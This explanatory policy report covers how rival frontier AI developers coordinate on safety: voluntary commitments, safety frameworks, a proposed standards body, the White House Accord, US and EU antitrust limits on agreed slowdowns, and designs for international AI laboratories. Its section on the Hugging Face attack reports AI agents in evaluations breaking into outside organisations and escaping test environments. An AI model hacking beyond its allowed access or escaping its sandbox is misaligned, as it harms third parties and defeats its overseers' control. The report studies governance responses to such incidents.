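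Neither company tested an unreleased model, so the exercise could not have stopped a dangerous release. It also depended on goodwill between the companies. Shortly after the tests, Anthropic cut off other OpenAI staff's access to Claude for breaking its terms of use, although it said it would still allow safety testing. In September 2026 Elon Musk, who runs xAI, proposed that competing developers test each other's models before release, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). Testing before release would catch problems earlier, but the developers would have to show each other their most valuable secrets.

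### Did the companies keep their promises?

Sixteen companies eventually made the White House commitments of 2023. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues used a detailed rubric to score each company on public evidence that it had kept the eight promises. The average score was just over 50%, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%. Scores were lowest for protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, with 11 of the 16 companies scoring zero.

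The researchers could score only what companies had disclosed, so a company that scored zero may still have protected its files well. But a promise is of little use to the public if nobody outside the company can tell whether it has been kept.

The companies made more specific promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen signed at first, including xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, and the number later rose to 20. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to define the level at which a severe risk would be intolerable and explain how the company would keep the risk below that level. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not do this.

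By spring 2025, 12 of the 20 companies had published a framework, according to a review by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, although xAI's was still a draft. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before the Seoul summit, so they were partly promising to do what they already did. The other nine published later, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, G42 and xAI in early February 2025, just before or during the Paris summit. This timing is good evidence that the promise changed what some companies did, or at least when they did it.

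The frameworks' content was weaker. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have reached only 52%. Most frameworks set no numerical limit on acceptable risk and did not say which capabilities would make the company pause development, although the Seoul text had asked for something close to this.

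Those criteria are demanding for such a young field, and a low score may partly reflect how little anyone knows about measuring AI risk. The study also graded written frameworks, so a company could be more or less careful in practice than its score indicates.

Disputes over particular releases have been hard to settle. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published the model's main safety information weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was keeping them. The commitments had not created a body to rule on such disputes.

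### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's investigation found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its agents had probably caused it.

The Forum's agreement had been in force for 16 months by then and covered models that act without human control. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had broken into three outside organisations during evaluations dating back to April. By the end of September, Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all confirmed that models had got out of test environments, Fladgate reports. All four companies belong to the Forum, so they would have had incidents to tell each other about.

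A warning in April might have led OpenAI to check its own evaluations, but only if Anthropic had noticed the problem by then and passed it on. It is not publicly known whether any member sent such a warning. The Forum had published general advice in May, urging companies to prepare incident response teams and rehearse their procedures.

No joint body is known to have led the response either. OpenAI itself investigated the attack and brought in METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit. All three published reports on 26 August, which gave the public far more detail than the Forum's updates do. But OpenAI decided whom to invite, and no rule required it to invite anyone. INPO, by contrast, told every other nuclear plant to study the Davis-Besse case. The Forum may have done something similar in private, but it has no known power to make its members respond.

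The attack gave the companies a reason to try something stronger. In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, cited it when he called for common safety standards and slower development.

### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed that the United States create an organisation modelled on FINRA, the body that polices American stockbrokers, to test the most powerful AI models before release. He wrote that it would need "substantial" funding, mostly from the industry, to pay for expert staff and the computing power that large tests need. On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working on the idea with Google and Anthropic, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

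The companies first wanted federal oversight. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that this plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. The companies then decided to go ahead without the government. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, which relied on unnamed sources, said the companies hoped to launch the Standards Authority by early 2027. Some later reports describe it as already running, but the companies have confirmed only that they are working on it.

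The Authority would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. It is unclear whether it would also test models itself, as Hassabis first proposed. If it did, it would need its own specialists, a great deal of compute and access to rival companies' unreleased models, but every developer would face the same examiner. An Authority that only certified auditors would be cheaper and could start sooner, but developers could choose the most lenient auditor.

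Certification could still prevent some of this. The Authority could require auditors to use the same tests, inspect a sample of their work and remove those who missed obvious problems. It could also collect fees from developers and assign the auditors itself, so that no auditor depended on pleasing the company it examined.

The companies have not said what would happen to a member that failed. Unlike FINRA, the Authority could not put a member out of business. It could publish failures, but the three founders would have to agree in advance to let it publish their own, which could embarrass them.

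### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and representatives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to four "layers" of control, which The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes at length:

1. Monitor its models during training and use for dangerous abilities and behaviour, and make sure that they do not hack into other systems.
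2. Give an internal team the job of checking that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. Hire an independent auditor or evaluator to check the same things.
4. Appoint an independent committee of the board to receive the reports of both and see that problems are fixed.

The layers are meant to back each other up. If a monitoring tool fails to detect that a model has reached an outside network, the internal team may notice, and if managers ignore the team, the auditor can tell the board. Banks use a similar arrangement. But all four layers ultimately answer to the company's own board, so they offer little protection if the directors want to release a model quickly.

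The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and share good practice, but they have no common standard for audits yet. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord names no shared auditor or testing method, so one company's auditor could run months of experiments while another's read through a file of procedures, and both companies could claim to have complied. The planned Authority could fill this gap if it certified auditors and told them what to test. Amazon and Microsoft, which belong to the Forum, did not sign the Accord.

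Trump called the Accord morally binding, but it creates no new legal requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. In October he named four officials to lead a Super Intelligence Force. Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, notes that the force has no statutory authority, so it cannot by itself order a company to do anything.

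Existing law may give the promises some force. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* argues that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against companies that deceive consumers, could punish a company for breaking its commitments because they are public. A case would be easiest to bring against a company that falsely claimed to have an auditor. Proving that a company's controls were not "robust" would be much harder, because the Accord does not define the word. Cato also sees an advantage in letting companies choose their auditors, since a government licensing system could be slow and rigid.

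There is little sign yet that the Accord has changed what companies do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who have access similar to an employee's, but Anthropic had promised this more than two weeks before it signed the Accord. At the start of December, an Axios article republished by Ya Libnan as *AI leaders beg* (2026) found no new laws and "no real enforcement" since Amodei's first essay in September. It quotes Amodei as saying that only a law can make every company comply.

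The joint statements have continued. On 4 December, executives from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon attended the launch of the Dumfries House Principles, which King Charles III had brought them together to write. One principle is that developers and the companies that use their models should share responsibility for foreseeable harms. *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (The National, 2026) reports that the principles are not meant to shape future regulation.

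### Do these bodies protect the largest companies?

In September, Aiden Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. The Straits Times reports that he accepts that AI needs rules but objects to his largest competitors writing them. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's proposals "regulatory capture", meaning that industry leaders shape regulation to suit themselves. The chairman of the FTC has voiced a similar suspicion about the companies' request for an antitrust exemption.

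Sacks's main argument is that fixed costs burden small developers more than large ones. If an audit costs $10 million, a developer with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of its revenue on it, while a start-up with $50 million spends 20%. Large developers could therefore support strict rules in good faith and still gain from them. A new company also cannot yet have a record of safety work, so the Forum's entry requirements may keep it out of the channel its larger rivals use to exchange warnings.

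In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that competition is pushing companies to take risks, and he wants more regulation. But he notes that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed slowing the industry down. Karpf argues that Amodei should not be the one to decide the pace, even if he is sincere.

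The usual reply to the complaint about cost is to apply the expensive rules only to the most capable models. The EU's AI Act does this with its compute threshold, and a start-up that adapts a small model for accountants would be exempt from the expensive rules. This answers most of Sacks's objection, but safety advocates quoted in the Axios article also worry about smaller models, especially those that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards. A lower threshold would cover more of these models but would also subject more small companies to these rules.

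Cost is also easier to deal with than control over the rules. The Authority could charge fees in proportion to revenue, as SEMATECH did up to a limit, and share safety warnings for free with any developer that could keep them secure. But Gomez would still face rules that his competitors had written. The Authority could give smaller developers and independent members a majority on its board, publish draft rules for comment and let companies appeal to someone outside the industry. The SEC hears appeals against FINRA's decisions, but the Authority's founders lost their equivalent when the executive order stalled.

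## Can rival AI companies lawfully agree to slow down?

Rival AI companies in the United States can lawfully warn each other about dangers and develop common safety tests. An agreement to slow down would probably break antitrust law unless Congress allowed it. Any company is free to slow down alone, but it risks falling behind competitors that don't. In 2026 several leading developers asked the US government for help with this problem.

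### What the developers proposed

In July, employees of frontier developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people signed it, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. They warned that their companies expected to automate AI research soon, and that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone could understand or control them. Every company and country faces pressure not to slow down alone, so the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace, though they did not ask for a pause.

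The signatories, who included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, disagreed about what should happen next. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman of the AI developer Thinking Machines wanted the companies to design the tools voluntarily before the government stepped in.

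Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out his plan:

1. Each frontier developer permanently admits embedded evaluators, who check whether it follows its own safety practices.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
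3. The United States and other democracies try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments, including China's.

A developer can take the first step without its rivals, as Anthropic did. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that developers have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly because they have trade secrets to protect. Those secrets also create a legal risk, because an evaluator who works inside several companies could carry one company's plans to another. Contracts would have to forbid this.

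The second step needs an agreement between competitors. The law firm Holland & Knight gives the example of a capability checkpoint. If a model could break into software at a certain success rate, its developer would have to pass agreed safety checks before developing it further or releasing it. Companies could also limit the compute they use for training or their use of AI to build better AI.

Amodei acknowledged that some of this would be "legally challenging". CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes his request that the government "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". A waiver for conversations would not clearly cover a joint decision to train less. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a much broader exemption that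 would let them carry out a coordinated slowdown.

### When one company pauses alone

Antitrust law leaves a company free to delay its own product. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some of its training and slowed other development. Anthropic announced on 30 November, in Amodei's second essay, that it had postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that the delay was not a response to any incident and that Amodei describes his company's measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

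Anthropic is also testing a waiting period. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that raises the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make the next one more capable. This gives its staff time to study the new model first. Amodei wants a law to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on every frontier developer, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Anthropic's own wait is less than a quarter of the shortest period he proposes. A shorter wait is understandable for a company acting alone, because its rivals can use the time to catch up.

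A pause is no longer one company's decision if it depends on what competitors do. For example, Anthropic can announce on its own that it will start training in January. But if it offered to wait until March provided that OpenAI did the same, and OpenAI accepted, the two companies would have an agreement.

### How US law judges an agreement between rivals

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, passed in 1890, bans agreements that restrain trade. A court first has to decide whether the companies agreed. It can infer an agreement from what they said and did, even if they signed nothing. But companies that merely notice and copy each other's behaviour do not break the law.

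If the companies did agree, a court judges the agreement in one of two ways. Some kinds of agreement, such as fixing prices or jointly limiting output, harm customers so reliably that courts treat them as illegal per se. The companies then cannot defend the agreement by pointing to its benefits, and the Justice Department can bring criminal charges against the people responsible. Courts judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason". The plaintiff must show that the agreement harms competition, and the companies can reply that it also helps competition, for example by making a new product possible. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a milder restriction would have brought the same benefit.

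Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat a pacing agreement as a limit on output, which would make it illegal per se. But courts usually reserve the per se rule for kinds of arrangements they have seen many times, and they have little experience with agreements between AI companies to slow down for safety.

The rule of reason might not protect the companies either, because of *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics barred engineers from discussing prices with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that competition on price would tempt engineers to do cheap and dangerous work. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether this was true. Under the rule of reason, companies may argue that an agreement promotes competition, but not that competition itself is dangerous. The Court added that an industry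 that wants an exception should ask Congress.

A group of Washington lawyers refused to take new cases defending poor clients until the city raised their fees. Higher fees might well have given the clients a better defence, but in 1990 the US Supreme Court held that the boycott was illegal per se, regardless of the lawyers' good intentions.

The courts' suspicion makes sense because an agreement to slow down can save the companies money. Suppose four developers each plan to spend $10 billion on a training run, mainly to keep up with the other three. If all four cancel, each saves $10 billion and none loses customers to the others. As in the racing game, each does better if they all hold back, and the same is true of companies that fix prices. Antitrust law normally keeps companies competing because their customers benefit. Supporters of pacing believe that the public would benefit more from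 restraint in this case. They may be right, but *Professional Engineers* makes it very hard for a judge to rule in their favour on that ground.

Developers can still defend some joint safety work by arguing that it helps competition. A common test would let customers compare models and choose a safer one, which would give developers more reason to compete on safety. This argument is much weaker for a limit on training, which would keep a better model off the market without helping customers compare models.

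### What the research and standards laws protect

Congress has reduced the antitrust risk of some joint work between competitors. The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984, which helped make SEMATECH possible, requires courts to judge joint research ventures by the rule of reason. A 1993 amendment extended this to joint production. Plaintiffs who win private antitrust cases normally receive three times their losses, but if a venture notifies the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days, they can recover only their actual losses, plus interest and legal costs.

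These laws would cover a joint laboratory that looked for ways to detect deception in AI models. They would not cover a rule requiring members to do less research of their own, unless the laboratory needed the rule to protect its confidential information. Members also lose the protection if they exchange information about prices, costs or marketing beyond what the joint work reasonably requires.

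In 2004 Congress gave similar protection to standards bodies. To qualify, a body must be open to interested parties, balance their interests, work by consensus and hear appeals. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI might qualify if its founders designed it this way, but a private club of three developers would not. The law protects only the standards body, so the companies on its committees would still face triple damages if they used a standard to restrain competition.

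Companies can also describe their plan to the Justice Department in advance and receive a business review letter stating whether the department currently intends to challenge it. The FTC gives similar advisory opinions. The department can change its mind after sending a favourable letter, and the letter does not stop customers or state governments from suing. Guidance from the agencies can still persuade a court in such cases, according to Mondaq.

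### Four agreements, from the safest to the riskiest

Developers take little legal risk when they share data about vulnerabilities. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said in a joint statement that companies warning each other about cyberattacks were unlikely to face antitrust problems if they exchanged technical details, such as the signature of an attack, and left out prices, output and business plans. A year later Congress exempted the sharing of cyber threat data from antitrust rules, originally for ten years. A jailbreak and the method for blocking it are close to this kind of information, while news that an unreleased model can design new drugs and will go on sale in March is closer to a business plan.

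Common safety tests carry somewhat more antitrust risk. Courts usually apply the rule of reason to industry standards, but members can rig a standard against a competitor. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), steel companies had recruited new members to a fire safety association to vote against approving plastic pipes for electrical wiring. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390, and the Supreme Court ruled that antitrust law applied to the scheme. An AI test could raise the same problem if only the largest developers could afford to take it. Developers can lower the risk by letting smaller companies help draft the test and letting each company decide how to respond to its score.

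Suppose instead that the developers agree not to release any model until it passes a certain test. Together they would be keeping some products off the market, though safety certificates in other industries can have the same effect. Whether the agreement is lawful depends largely on whether each company can release its model as soon as it passes. If company A passes in two weeks and company B needs six months, they still compete, and A gains from being better at safety. But if A has to wait for B, they have agreed on a release date.

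The government sued the largest US carmakers in 1969, alleging that they had similarly agreed to hold back pollution controls so that none would introduce them before the others. The carmakers settled without admitting this. They were accused of delaying a safety improvement, whereas AI developers would be delaying a possible danger, but *Professional Engineers* suggests that a court could give that difference little weight.

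A cap on training carries the most legal risk. Four developers might agree that none of them will use more than 10²⁷ FLOP in a training run for a year. Such a cap directly limits what each can produce, and the cooperative research laws do not cover it. Holland & Knight expects that if a court decided the cap's only purpose was to restrict production, even a compelling safety argument would probably not save it. The developers could reply that the cap was a necessary part of a joint safety programme, but a plaintiff would then ask why they could not do the safety research without it.

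Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union expressly covers agreements that limit technical development. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the cartel. The Commission did not object to other parts of their cooperation, such as a standard filler neck for the cleaning fluid. Companies can defend a restriction under Article 101 if it improves products or technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, goes no further than necessary and leaves enough competition. This gives developers more room to argue for safety than US law does, though they would have to prove all four points. They also could not escape Article 101 by avoiding a formal agreement. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust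 At Scale* (2026), writing about pricing software, notes that an exchange of information can be enough for an EU case.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's first essay, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country. The plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic* allege that the four companies agreed to slow development and that this made the subscriptions less valuable. They argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", which is close to the Supreme Court's reasoning about the engineers.

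The plaintiffs' main evidence is that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported Amodei's proposals on the day he published them. They also rely on the July statement, in which employees acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself. They also do not object to companies asking the government for regulation (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026).

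The public evidence of an agreement looks thin. Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* quotes Altman's reply, which agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier but promised only to let in independent evaluators. Musk wrote that Amodei was right. Neither named a limit on training or a date for a release. The July statement is also hard for the plaintiffs to use as evidence because it asked the government to act, and the Supreme Court has protected joint lobbying from antitrust claims since 1961. The plaintiffs would then have to show how a six-day-old agreement had harmed them. Private messages between the companies could make their case much stronger, but the plaintiffs will probably see those only if the judge lets the case go ahead.

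As of early December, no court appears to have ruled on the claims, but the lawsuit may affect the companies anyway. If OpenAI or Google now delayed a model soon after Anthropic did, the plaintiffs could offer the delay as further evidence of a deal. Each company therefore has a reason to record its reasons for any delay and to avoid discussing its schedule with the others.

### Should the government grant a waiver?

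Officials have shown little enthusiasm for an antitrust exemption. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said in September, meaning that large companies might be protecting themselves from new competitors. Stanley Woodward, who oversees the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested that existing law already allowed enough cooperation on safety. He offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern, and the department was reportedly considering new guidance. Two former officials, Lina Khan of the FTC and Jonathan Kanter of the Justice Department, also see no need for an exemption. Kanter argues that antitrust law does not prohibit genuine cooperation on safety and security.

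The companies disagree on how much government help they need to coordinate. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* quotes Altman as saying that OpenAI need not wait for an exemption to begin work on common safety requirements. Both he and Amodei can be right, because developers can start on tests and warnings today, but a joint limit on training would need government help.

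Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but wanted the agencies to explain what they would allow. One warned that industries have often used safety as an excuse for standards that hurt competitors. Another feared that if regulators accepted safety as a reason for reducing competition, other industries would ask them to accept other social goals too. Neither agency appears to have issued new guidance by early December.

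Critics outside government are harsher. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* agrees with Sacks that heavy regulation favours established companies such as Anthropic. It also questions whether evaluators will be independent, and reports that Anthropic is paying one of them, the consulting firm Accenture, $1 billion over five years. These objections do not show that AI is safe enough to develop at full speed.

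Only legislation can exempt the companies from antitrust law, so the White House Accord does not protect them, even though they promised in it to meet regularly and set standards. In 1940 the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of oil companies that had propped up petrol prices, and ruled that the tacit approval of federal officials would not have excused them.

The Defense Production Act might already allow rival companies to agree to slow down AI development. It lets companies make voluntary agreements for national defence under government supervision, and gives them a defence against antitrust claims if they follow the rules. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used it in 2020 to coordinate pandemic medical supplies. The attorney general would first have to find that no plan less harmful to competition would work. It is unclear whether an AI slowdown would qualify, and President Trump,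 who has called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX", seems unlikely to use the act this way.

Congress could instead impose the limits. In his second essay, Amodei calls for a law that would let a qualified agency block the training or release of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. He does not say what the thresholds should be, and setting them would be difficult. But developers that obeyed such a law would not be making an agreement with each other, so they would not need a waiver.

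## Would a joint international laboratory make AI safer?

Governments could pool money and staff in one international laboratory instead of asking rival companies to slow down. People usually call this a "CERN for AI", but they use the name for very different plans. A laboratory that only studied safety could help every developer, provided they let it examine their models. A laboratory that built frontier models would reduce racing only if the leading developers joined it or stopped competing with it, because otherwise it would be one more competitor.

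### Four international projects

Supporters of these plans draw on four earlier projects in particular.

| | CERN | ITER | Human Genome Project | Intelsat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Purpose** | Particle physics | An experimental fusion reactor | Reading all human DNA | Satellite communications |
| **Members** | 12 European states in 1954, 25 by 2025 | The EU, China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States | Laboratories in six countries | The United States and a few allies in 1964, many more states later |
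| **Money** | Yearly payments based on national income | Mostly parts that members make themselves | Each country's own research funders | Investment in proportion to use, with a return |
| **Votes** | One per state | Unanimity on major matters, otherwise weighted by contribution | None | Weighted by use |
| **Result** | Discovery of the Higgs boson in 2012 | Still under construction | Finished in 2003 | Coverage of every continent in 1969 |

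Germany pays about a fifth of CERN's budget but has one vote in its council, the same as a state that pays less than 1%. The founding treaty gives CERN a steady income, so it can plan decades ahead. Its council approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994, and physicists used it to find the Higgs boson 18 years later. The treaty also rules out military work and requires CERN to make its results public. Other countries can take part without joining, as the United States did when it contributed $531 million to the collider and its detectors.

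ITER took much longer to set up. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev backed the idea of a joint fusion project in 1985, but the members did not sign the construction agreement until 2006. The EU pays about 45% of the construction cost and the other six members about 9% each. They mostly contribute finished parts, because each wants its own companies to learn how to make them. Europe and South Korea, for example, shared the work of making the nine sections of the steel chamber at the reactor's centre. In 2022 ITER announced that some of the first sections did not fit together accurately enough to weld and needed repairs.

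ITER's managers cannot simply move work on a part to a better or cheaper factory, because each part is included in a member's contribution. The planned start of operations has slipped from 2016 to 2034, and the estimated cost has grown from about €5 billion to more than €20 billion. But ITER has kept rivals working together. Russia continued to deliver parts after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

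The Human Genome Project had no treaty. US government agencies and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, paid for most of it from 1990. In 1996 the project's leaders met in Bermuda and agreed to publish online the sequence of any stretch of DNA longer than 1,000 letters, preferably within 24 hours. The main funders made this a condition of their grants, so a laboratory that kept its data secret could lose its funding.

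Celera, a private company, entered the race in 1998, planning to finish first and sell access to its data. It could download the public project's results every day while keeping its own private. The public project responded by bringing its deadline forward and aiming for a rough draft first, which shows that a public project can speed up a race. Both sides announced drafts in June 2000, and the public project finished in 2003, two years early. Its rapid release of data seems to have helped later research. *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (Williams 2013) compared genes that Celera had sequenced first with genes that were public from the start. Celera's restrictions lasted two years at most, but they reduced later research and product development on its genes by 20–30%. Open release would likewise suit safety methods, but it would be reckless for a dangerous model.

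### How Intelsat shared control

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) presents Intelsat as a useful addition to models such as CERN, because satellites, like AI, were mainly a commercial technology with strategic importance. The United States led in communications satellites and could have built a global system alone. But AT&T's planned system would mainly have served rich countries, and the government wanted to win over developing countries during the Cold War. In 1962 Congress set up a private company, COMSAT, to build a global system with other nations. Two years later the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European states signed an interim agreement that created Intelsat. COMSAT managed the system and hired other companies to build the satellites.

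Each member's votes depended on its estimated use of the system, which gave the United States about 60%. New members would dilute this share, but the agreement kept it from falling below 50.5%. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5% of the votes on top of the United States' share. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so the United States needed at least 4% from Europe. If members failed to agree within 60 days on certain matters, such as the budget or a launch, the extra requirement fell to 8.5%. Europe could therefore delay these decisions but not block them. In practice, most decisions were unanimous.

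Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered every continent four years later. The United States gained early control of Intelsat by promising to renegotiate later, and a permanent agreement took effect in 1973. It capped the US vote at 40%, took management away from COMSAT by 1979 and made it easier for members to build regional systems. Those systems, and later fibre-optic cables, took much of Intelsat's business, and its members privatised it in 2001. Armed forces built their own satellites throughout this period, so Intelsat is weak evidence that states would share a technology with great military value.

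### What people mean by a "CERN for AI"

The name covers at least four plans:

- a network that gives scientists the chips, data and AI models they could not afford alone;
- a laboratory for research on AI safety;
- a European laboratory that would build its own advanced models and compete with American and Chinese developers;
- a single project that would build the world's most advanced AI in place of today's competing companies.

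The EU has begun to fund the scientific network. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* proposes four bodies, including a safety laboratory. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), written for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, presents a design for a European laboratory.

Three proposals describe a single international project. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes banning advanced AI development outside the project. *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, by Miles Brundage, formerly head of policy research at OpenAI, describes a coalition that grows step by step. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts Intelsat's system of shares and votes.

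| Proposal | Who joins | Who controls the models | What happens to private developers | Why racing might fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety laboratory, in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* | Governments, developers and civil society groups most concerned about risk, then more countries | Developers keep their own. | They carry on and give the laboratory access. | Shared methods make safety cheaper, but nobody has to slow down. |
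| European laboratory, by Petropoulos and colleagues | EU and nearby states, the UK, Switzerland and Canada | A board of national representatives | They carry on, and some license its models. | It sets an example that others may follow. |
| MAGIC, by Hausenloy and colleagues | Any state that accepts the treaty | MAGIC, on behalf of its members | They must stop training above a compute limit. | Nobody else may build advanced AI. |
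| Growing coalition, by Brundage | The United States and its allies first, eventually every country | The coalition, with wide public and government input | They pool compute and staff in stages. | A large lead gives the project time for safety. |
| Intelsat for AGI, by Forethought | The United States and eight allies, then other investors | Member states, with a US majority | They work under contract or buy shares. | Members ban outside frontier training, and other countries gain by holding back. |

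### A laboratory for safety research

*International Institutions for Advanced AI*, by researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities, describes four bodies, each based on existing organisations. It identifies a serious difficulty with each body.

The proposed expert commission would resemble the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which summarises research for governments. The panel drew on 14,000 papers for one recent assessment, but in 2023 there was still little research on the risks of advanced AI. The proposed standards organisation could use a penalty like the one in aviation, where states may refuse flights from countries that fail international safety checks. States could likewise refuse AI products from countries that ignored the standards, though AI may change too fast for the standards to keep up.

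The body for widening access would buy or commission AI for poorer countries, much as the vaccine alliance Gavi buys vaccines. Its hardest problem is that a model strong enough to help a country defend itself may also help an attacker.

Of the institutions that *International Institutions for Advanced AI* proposes, only the safety laboratory is modeled on CERN and ITER. It would have its own engineers and a lot of compute, and would study models under agreements with their developers. It would publish its safety findings but could license commercially useful inventions to members. Safety research comes closest to the problem that CERN solved, because it benefits everyone but few will pay for it. Governments would contribute for their whole countries, so no single company could free-ride by refusing to pay.

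Access to AI models is harder to arrange than money, because a visiting researcher could copy a model or learn how its developer built it. But researchers can write and run many tests through the interface that customers use. Research on a model's internal workings requires access to the weights, though an older model will often do. The laboratory could therefore start with older models and ask for more access as developers came to trust its security.

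The laboratory might also draw safety researchers away from the companies whose models most need safety work. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* suggests letting researchers work for both. They could then keep working with new models, but a company might hesitate to show unreleased work to someone who also works with its competitors.

### A European competitor

Petropoulos and colleagues want to make Europe less dependent on foreign AI and to make AI more trustworthy. They estimate that their laboratory would cost €30–35 billion over its first three years, including about €25 billion for data centres. Governments and the EU would provide most of the money at the start. Companies could pay for particular programmes, license models or rent spare computing power.

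A board of political representatives from the member states would make the most important decisions, with votes partly weighted by investment. Companies could advise the board but not vote. An executive director would run the laboratory from day to day, so that governments could not steer each grant towards their own industries. Independent experts would check whether the work still served the public and whether a model was safe enough to release.

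The laboratory would let anyone download the weights of its low-risk models, license the weights of riskier ones to approved companies, and run the most dangerous models itself, giving customers only the outputs. It would also divide its research by risk. Teams across Europe could work on ordinary projects, while staff in a secure building handled anything that might help an attacker.

None of this limits what other developers do. The laboratory could show that strict safety rules are practical, and customers who preferred its models would give competitors a reason to adopt similar rules. But it would also put commercial pressure on them. Its budget comes to roughly €10–12 billion a year, whereas Microsoft alone planned to spend $80 billion on infrastructure in 2025. If the laboratory fell behind, its member governments might press it to catch up by cutting safety work. Petropoulos and colleagues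 reply that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, achieved strong results with less money. That makes a European laboratory more plausible, but it also means that other developers could compete for less money.

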